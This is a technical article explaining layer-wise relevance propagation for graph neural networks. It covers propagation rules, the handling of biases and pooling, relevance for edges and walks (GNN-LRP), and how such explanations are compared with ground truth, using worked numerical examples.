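# Layer-wise relevance propagation on graph neural networks and how well it matches known ground truth

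## Graph neural networks, relevance propagation and what counts as ground truth

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's output and passes it back through the layers, giving each input a positive or negative share. The method dates from 2015 and was first used on image classifiers. Since 2019 researchers have also applied it to graph neural networks (GNNs), which make predictions about connected things, such as atoms in a molecule, people in a social network or words in a sentence.

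An explanation of this kind can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers often compare it with a ground truth, meaning the parts of the input already known to determine the correct answer. Graphs suit this check well because researchers can simulate a process on a graph with a simple rule, or pick a molecular property that chemists partly understand. The comparison is indirect, though, because the network may have learned something other than the rule.

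### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. Nodes and edges can have features, which are numbers that describe them. In a graph of people, a node's features might show whether the person is sick and whether they are immune, and an edge's feature might show whether two people meet in person or only online. Edges don't need features, since the fact that two nodes are joined is already information.

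A GNN processes a graph in rounds of message passing. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) splits each round into two steps. In the aggregate step, each node adds its neighbours' current numbers to its own (other designs take the average or the maximum). In the combine step, a small neural network, the same one for every node, turns each node's result into a new set of numbers for that node.

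Let the matrix Hₜ₋₁ hold one row of numbers per node after round t − 1, and let the matrix Λ show which nodes are joined, with each node also joined to itself. The aggregate step is Zₜ = ΛHₜ₋₁, and the combine step applies a function Cₜ to each row of Zₜ to give the corresponding row of Hₜ. After the last round, a readout function turns the final rows into a prediction.

In a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, B's numbers depend on both A and C after one round, but A's depend only on A and B. After two rounds, A's numbers also depend on C, because they are updated from B's, which already depended on C. In general, information can travel across at most T edges in a network with T rounds.

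The matrix Λ appears in every round. An image classifier receives its whole input at the first layer. A GNN also receives its node features there, but the edges help determine the connections in every layer. It is therefore not obvious which inputs LRP should divide the output among, and much of the work on extending LRP to graphs addresses this problem.

Two kinds of task recur in tests of explanations. In node classification, the network predicts a class for each node, such as whether a person will catch a disease in the next step of an outbreak. In graph regression, it predicts a continuous value for a whole graph, such as a molecule's solubility in water. Both examples come from *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019). The readout for a single node can use that node's final row alone, while the readout for a whole graph has to pool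 the rows of all the nodes, for example by summing them. Graph classification, which sorts whole graphs into classes such as mutagenic and harmless molecules, pools in the same way.

### Dividing the output backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to identify which pixels of an image led to a classifier's decision. The classifier outputs a score f(x) for an image x, and a score above zero means that an object, such as a cat, is present. LRP writes this score as a sum of relevances, one per pixel. A pixel's relevance is positive if it counts as evidence for the cat and negative if it counts as evidence against it.

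LRP assigns relevance one layer at a time, starting with the output neuron, whose relevance is the output itself. That neuron computes its value from the neurons below it, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by the connection weight. LRP divides the output neuron's relevance among them in proportion to those contributions, then repeats the step for each lower neuron. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

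Suppose an output neuron receives +3 from one hidden neuron and −1 from another, and so puts out 2. The two hidden neurons get relevances of 3 and −1. Now suppose that the hidden neuron with relevance 3 had itself received 4 from input *a* and 2 from input *b*. Its relevance splits in the same two-to-one ratio, so that *a* gets 2 and *b* gets 1. At every stage the relevances add up to 2, the original output. This property is conservation:

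f(x) = sum of relevances in the top layer = … = sum of relevances of the inputs.

In practice it often holds only approximately. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs part of the relevance under the simplest rules.

Conservation is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample. One could divide an output among the neurons in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. In the example above, the hidden neurons would then receive 1.5 and 0.5. The sum is still 2, but the neuron that pulled the output down now appears to have supported it. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Many propagation rules, the formulas for dividing each layer's relevance, satisfy these constraints, and they can give different explanations of the same prediction.

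### What made up the output, and what would change it

The older way to explain a prediction is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the output. LRP and the gradient measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because both come from a backward pass through the network and give one score per input.

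*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a linear model to contrast relevance with gradient-based scores. The model's output is the sum of each input x multiplied by its weight w, so dividing up the output gives each input the relevance x·w. A gradient-based score is w² or the absolute value of w, and doesn't depend on x. If a feature is absent, so that x is zero, its relevance is zero however large its weight, but its gradient score can still be the highest of all. The paper shows this effect in a real classifier with a picture of a scooter. LRP highlighted the scooter, while the gradient method highlighted stretches of empty street because putting something like a motorbike there would have raised the score.

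The same difference should appear on graphs. Suppose a person has one sick friend and one healthy friend, and has just caught a disease from the sick one. If the network encodes "healthy" as zero, the healthy friend's state contributes nothing to the prediction. The gradient with respect to that state may still be large, because the prediction would have been even more certain if that friend had also been sick.

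Gradients can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and x is responsible for it, but the gradient is zero. Neural networks contain many such flat regions.

This does not make the gradient wrong, and someone who wants to know how to change an input may prefer it. But even that use is doubtful on graphs, because an edge is either present or absent, and a tiny change to it does not correspond to anything real.

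Studies of LRP on graphs usually compare it with some of the following methods:

- **Sensitivity analysis**, also called saliency, scores each input by the size of the gradient, typically squared.
- **Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also sends gradients backwards but sets negative ones to zero on the way, which leaves only the features that push the output up.
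- **Integrated gradients (IG)**, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled.
- **GNNExplainer**, from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, searches for a small set of edges and node features that by themselves preserve the network's prediction.

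IG solves the problem in the flat-function example. Between a baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, IG scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This makes IG closely related to LRP, which also accounts for a whole output rather than a small change in it.

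GNNExplainer learns a mask that gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. It tunes these weights by gradient descent to keep as few edges as possible while preserving the prediction, and it learns a second mask for features in the same way. This requires a new optimisation for each prediction, whereas LRP computes its scores from the trained network without further learning.

### The move to graphs in 2019

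Researchers began applying LRP to graph neural networks over a few months in 2019. Baldassarre and Azizpour used it, together with sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation, on their infection and solubility tasks. Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, applied it to a network that classifies sentences from scientific abstracts, where each sentence is a graph of the grammatical dependencies between its words. The same year, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted several related methods in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They did not include LRP by name, but one of their methods, Excitation Backpropagation, uses a redistribution rule that Samek and colleagues had already equated with one of LRP's. Conversely, Schwarzenberg and colleagues counted Xie and Lu (2019), *Interpreting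 and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, as an earlier use of LRP, although its method multiplies gradients by node features.

### Three meanings of ground truth

In this literature "ground truth" can mean the rule that generated the labels, expert knowledge of the domain, or the network's own computation.

When researchers make the data themselves, they know the rule that determines the labels. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's simulation, a sick person infects everyone they have a non-virtual connection to, except people who are immune, so each new infection can be traced to a sick neighbour and the edge between them. For one dataset, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, added some random edges as noise, and labelled each node by its place in a house (top, middle or bottom) or as outside all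 of them. The edges of the house serve as the correct explanation, and a method scores well if it ranks them above the other edges. Bach and colleagues had already taken this approach when they introduced LRP, testing it on artificial images whose labels depended only on whether a polygon was present.

When the data are real, researchers use expert knowledge in place of a known labelling rule. Ying and colleagues also used MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Nobody wrote the rule behind those labels, but chemists know that NH₂ and NO₂ groups are mutagenic, and Ying and colleagues counted it in their method's favour that it picked these groups out. Likewise, Baldassarre and Azizpour compared their explanations of solubility with the knowledge that OH groups make a molecule more soluble. Such knowledge is less precise than a labelling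 rule because it covers what tends to matter across many molecules, not every atom that matters in a particular one.

An explanation of a prediction should describe the network's own computation, and it is faithful to the extent that it does, whether or not that computation matches a chemist's reasoning. The computation is therefore the ground truth for faithfulness, but nobody knows it in advance. People need LRP because they cannot simply read off how a trained network uses its inputs.

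There is no settled view on whether a faithful explanation should describe a network's internal steps or only its input-output behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues required that two networks which give the same output for every possible input receive the same explanation, even if their internal steps differ. LRP fails this requirement because it follows the internal steps. They considered this a defect, since an accident of training could then change the explanation without changing any prediction. Their objection is strongest when the user cares only about the network's behaviour. But someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer might expect different internal steps to have different explanations.

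Most tests use the labelling rule or expert knowledge to draw conclusions about the network's computation. They assume that a network that predicts well has learned the rule. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) still makes this assumption when it compares eight explanation methods with "ground-truth explanations" on datasets such as TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, and on MUTAG.

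The assumption is often reasonable, especially when the rule is simple and the network is nearly always right. But when an explanation disagrees with the rule, either the explanation method or the network could be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, so they argued from axioms instead. Tests that delete parts of the input and measure how the prediction score changes examine the network's computation more directly, but the score may fall merely because the network has never seen anything like the damaged input.

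## How relevance is passed back through a graph network

In a graph network, LRP's backward pass has to undo the readout and then each round of message passing, down to the node features.

### The backward pass, step by step

1. Choose the output to explain. In node classification this is one node's score for one class, and every other node starts with a relevance of zero. For a whole graph it is the score of one class, or the predicted value.
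2. Undo the readout. Each node receives relevance in proportion to what its final numbers contributed to the output.
3. Undo the combine step. Within each node, relevance moves from the numbers that came out of the small neural network to the aggregated numbers that went in.
4. Undo the aggregate step. Each node's relevance goes back to the node itself and to its neighbours, in proportion to what each of them sent.
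5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every earlier round, down to the node features.
6. Sum over each node's features, if the explanation should score nodes and not single features.

For step 1, Schwarzenberg and colleagues used the winning class's score before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. DIG, a software library for graph networks, lets the user start from one node's score or the whole graph's.

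In a worked example on the chain A–B–C, each node has one feature, and the values are 2, 1 and 1. The network has a single round, in which every node adds its own feature to those of its neighbours, multiplies the sum by a weight of 1 and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Node A gets 2 + 1 = 3, B gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and C gets 1 + 1 = 2. The readout adds these up, so the output is 9.

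Going back, the readout divides the 9 into 3, 4 and 2. Undoing the combine step changes nothing, because each node has only one number. The aggregate step then divides each node's relevance among the features that went into it:

| | To A's feature | To B's feature | To C's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| From B's 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From C's 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

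The relevances add up to 9. B and C have the same feature value, but B gets more because its feature reaches three nodes and C's reaches two. If we were explaining only B's score of 4, we would use only the middle row, and the relevances would be 2, 1 and 1.

A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. The output is 2a + 3b + 2c, where a, b and c are the three features. Its gradient is 2, 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its feature value gives 4, 3 and 2.

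In every ReLU network, the simplest form of LRP, which divides relevance in proportion to contributions, is equivalent to gradient times input. The relevance of neuron k can be written as aₖcₖ, where aₖ is its activation and cₖ is a factor that equals 1 at the output. An active neuron's value is the sum of the contributions aⱼwⱼₖ from the neurons below, where wⱼₖ is the connection weight. Dividing aₖcₖ in proportion to those contributions gives neuron j a relevance of aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ. Its factor is therefore Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, which is how the chain rule computes a gradient. Neurons that ReLU has set to zero have neither relevance nor gradient. Anything LRP adds to gradient times input must therefore come from its other propagation rules.

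In step 6, Schwarzenberg and colleagues add up the relevances of a node's features with their signs, so the node scores still sum to the output. *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (Xie, Liu and Shen, 2022) adds up their absolute values instead. A node whose two features have relevances of +3 and −3 scores 0 by the first method and 6 by the second. The absolute version gives high scores to nodes whose features have large relevances of either sign, but its scores no longer sum to the output. Baldassarre and Azizpour would often skip this step because a node's features can be meaningful separately, unlike a pixel's colour channels. If a person's features include "sick" and "immune", a single score for the person hides which one mattered.

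### Five ways to divide relevance

Proportional division can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +3 and −2.9, it outputs 0.1. Dividing a relevance of 0.1 then gives the neurons below it 3 and −2.9, each about thirty times that amount in magnitude. If the contributions cancel exactly, the formula divides by zero. Bach and colleagues noted this second problem when they introduced the formula, and most other rules change the denominator in some way.

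Let zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the layer above, and let zₖ be the sum of all contributions to k. A superscript plus or minus means that only the positive or only the negative contributions count. All five rules have the form Rⱼ = Σₖ sⱼₖRₖ and differ only in the share sⱼₖ. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to a neuron that receives +3 and −1, outputs 2 and has a relevance of 2. In this example, activations are never negative, as is the case after ReLU.

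| Rule | Share sⱼₖ | Relevance for +3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / zₖ | 3 and −1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.5) | zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) | 2.4 and −0.8 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | (zⱼₖ + γzⱼₖ⁺) / (zₖ + γzₖ⁺) | 2.4 and −0.4 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | αzⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ + βzⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻, with α + β = 1 | 4 and −2 |
| Z-plus | zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ | 2 and 0 |

The epsilon rule pushes the denominator away from zero. In the example, the two shares add up to 1.6, so 0.4 of the relevance is lost. The amount lost depends on the size of ε. Baldassarre and Azizpour set it to 10⁻¹⁶, which only prevents division by zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, uses ε = 1 in the network's final layer, enough to absorb a noticeable part of the relevance wherever the contributions are small.

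The other three rules in the table conserve the total but treat negative contributions differently. Z-plus ignores them, so every input's relevance has the same sign as the output and the explanation can't show evidence against a prediction. Schwarzenberg and colleagues used this rule and listed adding negative evidence as future work. The gamma rule ranges from LRP-0 when γ = 0 to z-plus when γ is very large. The alpha-beta rule also becomes z-plus when α = 1 and β = 0, but with β = −1 it exaggerates the conflict between positive and negative contributions.

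Schnake and colleagues preferred the gamma rule because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the noise also affects LRP-0. But they used LRP-0 for SchNet, a network that predicts the properties of molecules, because it lacks the arrangement of ReLU layers that the gamma rule relies on. In those experiments, LRP and gradient times input are the same method, and any advantage over other methods cannot come from the propagation rule.

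LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all give the same result when no contribution is negative, as in the chain A–B–C. The choice of rule matters when contributions have mixed signs, as they do in practically all trained networks.

### Why Baldassarre and Azizpour chose the epsilon rule

Baldassarre and Azizpour tried the alpha-beta rule and found it unstable whenever β was not zero and the inputs or weights contained zeros. Their inputs had many zeros because they used one-hot coding for categories such as atom type, which represents each category as a row of zeros with a single 1. Their weights had many zeros because they trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They chose the epsilon rule as the simpler and more robust option, although it lacks the alpha-beta rule's control over the balance of positive and negative relevance.

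They don't explain the instability, but the formula suggests a cause. Suppose a neuron receives +3 and −0.001. With α = 2 and β = −1, the first contribution gets a relevance of about 6 and the second about −3, although the second is almost zero. If the second contribution is exactly zero, the negative part of the formula becomes 0/0. A program that skips the undefined part no longer conserves relevance. In the graph layer of the chain example, where nothing is negative, it would give the three features a total of 18 instead of 9.

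There is a discrepancy in how their paper presents the epsilon rule. The appendix prints it with positive parts only:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ⁺ / (zₖ⁺ + bₖ⁺ + ε) × Rₖ

Here bₖ⁺ is the positive part of the neuron's bias. This is the z-plus rule with a small constant added, and it would give every input the same sign as the output. But the paper's figures show mixed signs. In one, a person catches the disease, and LRP gives negative relevance to that person having been healthy before and positive relevance to the sick neighbour and the non-virtual contact between them. Mixed signs require the standard epsilon rule, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* prints with signed contributions. The code that Baldassarre and Azizpour released also keeps the signs. The formula printed in the appendix is therefore almost certainly a slip,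 and a program based on it alone would not implement the standard rule behind their results.

### The rule for a graph convolution layer

A graph convolution is the most common kind of message-passing round. Its combine step is a single matrix of weights followed by ReLU. Capital letters J and K will stand for nodes, and small letters for the numbers that a node holds. The rule that Schnake and colleagues give for this layer, summed up to node level, is

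R(J,j) = Σ λ(J,K) · h(J,j) · ŵ(j,k) / P(K,k) × R(K,k),

where the sum runs over every node K and every number k that it holds. The symbols mean the following:

- R(J,j) is the relevance of the j-th number of node J before the round, and R(K,k) is the relevance of the k-th number of node K after it.
- λ(J,K) is the entry of the matrix Λ for the connection from J to K. It is zero if there is no edge.
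- h(J,j) is the j-th number of node J before the round.
- ŵ(j,k) = w(j,k) + γ·max(0, w(j,k)), where w(j,k) is the trained weight. This is the gamma rule, and γ = 0 turns it into LRP-0.
- P(K,k) is the sum of λ(J,K)·h(J,j)·ŵ(j,k) over all nodes J and numbers j, so that the shares add up to 1.

In the chain example, P is 4 for B, so A receives 1 · 2 · 1 / 4, or one half, of B's relevance. Schnake and colleagues keep the contributions of different nodes K separate in their own version, which is how they obtain relevance for walks.

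The formula undoes the combine and aggregate steps together, whereas Xie and colleagues undo them one at a time. They first divide each node's relevance among its aggregated numbers according to the weights, then divide each aggregated number's relevance among the neighbours according to Λ. If ε is negligible, this gives the same result as LRP-0, because each aggregated number appears in the numerator of the first step and the denominator of the second, and so cancels. However, they add ε without regard to the sign of the sum, so when the sum is negative, the denominator moves towards zero instead of away from it.

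Both versions treat Λ as part of the model. Schwarzenberg and colleagues explain that if the matrix counted as an input, it could receive part of the relevance, and conservation would be hard to maintain. After training, they therefore rebuild each aggregate step as an ordinary layer whose fixed weights are the entries of Λ, and apply the usual rule to it. They also move the ReLU so that this layer never receives negative numbers. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) treats aggregation the same way for graphs of cells in tissue.

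Some networks also update the edges. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's design, the network computes new numbers for each edge from the edge's own features and those of the people at its two ends, then combines the numbers from each person's incoming edges. Relevance passes back from each person to the incoming edges, then from each edge to its features, sender and receiver. This is how the non-virtual contact in the infection example could receive its own score.

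Xie and colleagues explain predictions about graphs that change over time. Their network runs a graph convolution on each snapshot and feeds the results into a gated recurrent unit, which mixes a node's old state with a newly computed one. Their method first passes relevance back through time, dividing it at each step between the old state and the new one in proportion to how much each contributed. It then passes relevance back through the graph of each snapshot. The method treats the gates, which set the proportions of the mixture, as constants and gives them no relevance. This leaves out part of what the network does, because a gate can determine whether any old information is kept.

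The backward pass needs little special code. Schnake and colleagues replace each layer's output h with p × (h/p), where p is the same sum computed with the modified weights ŵ, and treat the ratio h/p as a constant when computing gradients. The prediction doesn't change, because p cancels. Automatic differentiation then computes the gradient through p alone, and multiplying that gradient by the input gives the relevance under the gamma rule. DIG's code does the same but adds a small ε to p.

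### Biases

The chain example had no biases. Now let every node subtract 1 before ReLU. The hidden values become 2, 3 and 1, and the output is 6. There are several ways to handle the three biases:

| Treatment | A | B | C | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases in the denominator | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| Biases left out of the denominator | 2.83 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 0 | 6 |
| Each bias spread evenly over its node's inputs | 3.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0 | 6 |

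If the bias counts as another contribution, it is included in the denominator and receives a share of the relevance. A's relevance of 2 then splits into 2 for A's feature, 1 for B's feature and −1 for the bias. The features still get 9 in total, and the biases get −3. This again equals gradient times input, since subtracting a constant from an active neuron doesn't change the gradient.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator spreads its effect across the features. A's relevance of 2 splits into 1.33 and 0.67, B's relevance of 3 into 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and C's relevance of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5. The features' relevances sum to the output, but each feature receives less than it contributed, and how much less depends on the node it passed through. The bias cut C's hidden value by half, from 2 to 1, but B's by only a quarter.

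The last row follows Bach and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier, which assigns every input an equal share of the bias, regardless of the input's value.

Studies of graph networks differ in how they handle biases. Baldassarre and Azizpour assign some relevance to the biases and accept that the input relevances won't sum to the output. They consider the biases' share uninterpretable because a bias belongs to the network, not the graph. Xie and colleagues also assign a share to the biases of their recurrent unit. Schwarzenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by training a network without biases.

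The three treatments rank the nodes in the same order in the small example, but they may not in a real network. Anyone who checks an implementation by comparing the sum of the relevances with the output also has to know which treatment the code uses.

### Sum, mean and max pooling

A node in a graph may have two neighbours or two thousand, whereas an image classifier combines a fixed number of neighbouring pixels. The function that pools a node's neighbours therefore has a large effect on the explanation.

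Sum pooling spreads relevance over all neighbours in proportion to the values they sent. Mean pooling gives the same proportions, because it divides every contribution by the same number. If one neighbour sends 4 and another sends 0, the mean is 2. LRP assigns all the relevance to the first neighbour, even though the second halved the mean by increasing the number of neighbours.

Max pooling passes on only the largest value, so relevance goes back only to the neighbour that supplied that value. Baldassarre and Azizpour give the example of a healthy person with two sick neighbours, either of whom would explain the infection. When the network used max pooling, LRP, sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation all found only one of the two neighbours. With sum pooling, the explanations included both.

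That reason alone does not justify switching to sum pooling. Baldassarre and Azizpour also tested an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours. The network with max pooling correctly predicted that this person would stay healthy, but the one with sum pooling did not. They point out that even small contributions can add up to a wrong answer in a large neighbourhood. On the solubility task, however, max pooling predicted much worse than sum or mean. The pooling function should be chosen to suit the task, and the explanation method has to work with that choice.

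One remedy keeps max pooling in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with an Lp-norm, (Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p), which is close to the maximum when p is large. Each neighbour then gets relevance in proportion to xᵢᵖ, so two equally sick neighbours get equal shares. But many small values can still outweigh a few large ones, so no fixed p works for neighbourhoods of every size. If two neighbours each send 1 and a hundred others each send 0.5, the two get only 7% of the relevance between them with p = 2, and 95% with p = 10. With ten thousand others, the two get only 17% even with p = 10.

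Baldassarre and Azizpour raise this objection themselves and suggest a search instead. For each neighbour, the search would compute what the network would have predicted if that neighbour's value had been the maximum. Only neighbours that lead to a prediction similar to the original would receive relevance. In the infection example, this would select both sick neighbours and ignore the healthy ones. The search would require extra forward passes for each neighbour and a threshold for what counts as similar. Baldassarre and Azizpour report no results with it.

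### Edges without features and features coded as zero

In many graphs, edges have no features or all have identical ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns relevance only to input features, so such an edge receives none, even if the prediction depended entirely on it. In a graph of how an infection spreads, for example, a map of relevant nodes can show that a sick person mattered to the prediction without showing which people the infection passed through.

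Baldassarre and Azizpour propose reading the relevance at the intermediate steps, where it travels along the edges. In the chain example without biases, A's feature received 2 from B, and B's feature received 1 from A, so the edge A–B carried 3. The edge B–C carried 2. The remaining 4 passed through each node's connection to itself.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues apply this idea to sentences. They record how much relevance each edge carried in each round and add these amounts to get a total for the edge. Each round carries the whole output, so with two rounds the totals over all edges and self-connections sum to twice the output. In a sentence about the number of patients in a trial, the last layer put much of the relevance on the word "116". Relevance in the lower layers showed that this word's representation had taken in information from "total" and "patients" in two steps. Scores for the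 input words alone would hardly have revealed this.

This recovers the importance of edges that exist, but missing edges receive no relevance under any of the five rules because their λ(J,K) is zero. Missing edges can still affect the outcome, as a person may stay healthy because they never meet anyone sick.

Features coded as zero also receive no relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore coded the yes-or-no features of the infection task as +1 and −1, so that "healthy" could receive relevance too. In one of their graphs, nobody is sick, and the network correctly predicts that a certain person will stay healthy. LRP attributed most of the negative output to that person's own "not sick" feature.

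Recoding the states from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 changes LRP's explanations even when it changes no predictions. Suppose a sick neighbour raises a score by 2 compared with a healthy one. With 0 and 1, the network can use a weight of 2, and the neighbour's state gets a relevance of 2 if sick and 0 if healthy. With −1 and +1, the same scores require a weight of 1 and a bias of 1, so the state gets 1 if sick and −1 if healthy, and the bias always gets 1. The explanations differ because zero represents a healthy neighbour in the first network and the midpoint between healthy and sick in the second.

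The better coding depends on whether a feature's absence is useful information. It is useful to know that a neighbour is not sick. For atom types, coding absence as zero seems better, because an explanation of solubility doesn't need to list all the elements an oxygen atom is not.

### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for LRP rests on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus the gradient times the distance. Bach and colleagues considered explaining a classifier this way, using a reference input x₀ where the score is zero. The score f(x) is then roughly the sum over all inputs of the gradient at x₀ times the difference between x and x₀. The approximation is good only if x₀ is close to x, and the user must choose x₀.

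Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this single large expansion with many small ones, one for each neuron. Schnake and colleagues adapt the argument to graphs. They assume that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a factor that stays nearly constant when the activations below it change a little. Dividing the relevance then amounts to dividing the activation, which is a simple function of the layer below. If the resulting relevances again have the form of an activation times a nearly constant factor, the same argument applies to the next layer down, and so on to the input.

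The justification depends largely on the factor being nearly constant. Under LRP-0 the factor is the gradient, which in a ReLU network is constant until some neuron switches on or off. Under the gamma rule, which Schnake and colleagues recommend, the factor includes the ratio h/p. This ratio varies with the activations, so the justification is only approximate for that rule.

They also prove that a higher-order expansion in the edges, which is the basis of walk relevance, divides up the whole output if the combine and readout functions are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous. Positively homogeneous means that multiplying a function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Layers of ReLU neurons without biases meet both conditions. Under the same conditions, gradient times input divides the whole output among the node features. In the chain example without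 biases, doubling all the features doubles the output from 9 to 18. With biases, the output goes from 6 to 15 instead of 12, and the difference of 3 is the amount that the features could not account for.

Under these conditions, the relevances are guaranteed to add up to the prediction, but the guarantee doesn't cover the individual values. Checking the total can expose a programming error, but it can't show which rule describes the network best, because the shares sum to 1 by construction under each of LRP-0, gamma and z-plus.

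Bach and colleagues suggested adding requirements to narrow the choice. One is that when a neuron's relevance and total input are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than a smaller one. This rules out some bad ways of dividing the relevance, but they note that it does not determine the exact values.

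## Relevance of walks through the graph

LRP's score for a node sums everything the node's features contributed to the output, whichever path the information took. In the chain A–B–C with one round and no biases, B's score of 3 combines 1 that stayed at B, 1 that went to A and 1 that went to C. Keeping these amounts separate gives relevance to walks, which are sequences of nodes with one node per layer. The chain has seven walks. A→A and A→B have a relevance of 2 each, the other five (B→A, B→B, B→C, C→B and C→C) have 1 each, and the total is still 9.

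This matters for questions about a group of nodes. The relevance scores of the walks that stay inside {A, B} add up to 6, but the scores of nodes A and B add up to 7, because B's score includes the walk B→C, which leaves the group. The total of 6 matches what the network would output if C were deleted from the graph, since A and B would then each have a value of 3.

### Edges that matter jointly

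A second round of the same kind changes the nodes' values from 3, 4 and 2 to 7, 9 and 6. The output is 22, and the node scores are 10, 7 and 5. Deleting the edge A–B lowers the output by 12, and deleting B–C lowers it by 9. Deleting both lowers it by 18, which is 3 less than the sum of the separate reductions. That sum counts the walks A→B→C (which contributes 2) and C→B→A (which contributes 1) twice, because they use both edges and deleting either edge removes them. Separate scores for nodes or edges cannot show this joint effect.

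Schnake and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary LRP treating only the node features as input, although the edges enter at every layer. A node's score may therefore reflect its importance in the first layer only, and it can't show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP (posted in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022), treats the edges as the input instead.

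### A Taylor expansion in the edges

Suppose the features are fixed and the output is a function f(Λ) of the edge matrix. In the two-round chain,

f(Λ) = Σ λ(I,J) · λ(J,K) · h(I),

where the sum runs over all walks I→J→K and h(I) is the feature of the node where the walk starts. Every term contains two entries of Λ, so doubling all the entries multiplies the output by four. With T rounds, f(sΛ) = s^T · f(Λ) for any positive number s.

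This scaling holds under the two conditions from the previous section, piecewise linear and positively homogeneous functions. The proof by Schnake and colleagues that a Taylor expansion of order T then accounts for the whole output has four steps:

1. Near the actual graph, f is a polynomial in the entries of Λ, and every term has degree exactly T. The same polynomial applies all along the line from Λ towards zero, because shrinking all edges together never switches a ReLU on or off.
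2. The expansion uses sΛ as its reference point and lets s go to zero.
3. Derivatives of order below T still contain entries of Λ, so they vanish at the reference point. Derivatives of order above T are zero everywhere.
4. Only the terms of order T remain, and they add up to f(Λ).

Each remaining term belongs to a bag of T edges, a collection in which order doesn't matter and edges may repeat:

R(bag) = (1/α!) · ∂^T f / (∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T

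Here λ₁ to λ_T are the entries for the edges in the bag, and α! is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs. With this expansion, the user does not have to search for a suitable reference point, unlike with the first-order expansion that Bach and colleagues considered for images.

A bag can contain several walks. In the two-round chain, the bag with the steps A→B and B→A contains both A→B→A (relevance 2) and B→A→B (relevance 1), so its relevance is 3. Walks are more detailed than bags because they also show in which round the information crossed each edge.

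The proof does not cover networks with biases or with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For their experiments on synthetic graphs, Schnake and colleagues trained networks whose biases could not be positive, because LRP conserves relevance better when biases are negative.

### Fixing one node in each layer

Computing derivatives of order T directly is impractical for a large network, but Schnake and colleagues show that a sequence of first-order steps gives the same result. The procedure starts with the last step of a walk, from L to M, and multiplies the output's gradient with respect to λ(L,M) by λ(L,M). The result still depends on the edges in lower layers, so the procedure differentiates it with respect to the previous step, and so on down to the first layer. They call this version GNN-GI, for gradient times input.

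GNN-LRP replaces each of these steps with an LRP step. For a graph convolution, this changes the rule from the previous section in one place. The ordinary rule sums over every node K that receives information from J, while GNN-LRP fixes K and sums only over the numbers k that K holds:

R(J,j | K,L,…) = Σₖ λ(J,K) · h(J,j) · ŵ(j,k) / P(K,k) × R(K,k | L,…)

The nodes after the vertical bar are those the walk visits later. Summing over j at the end gives the relevance of the whole walk.

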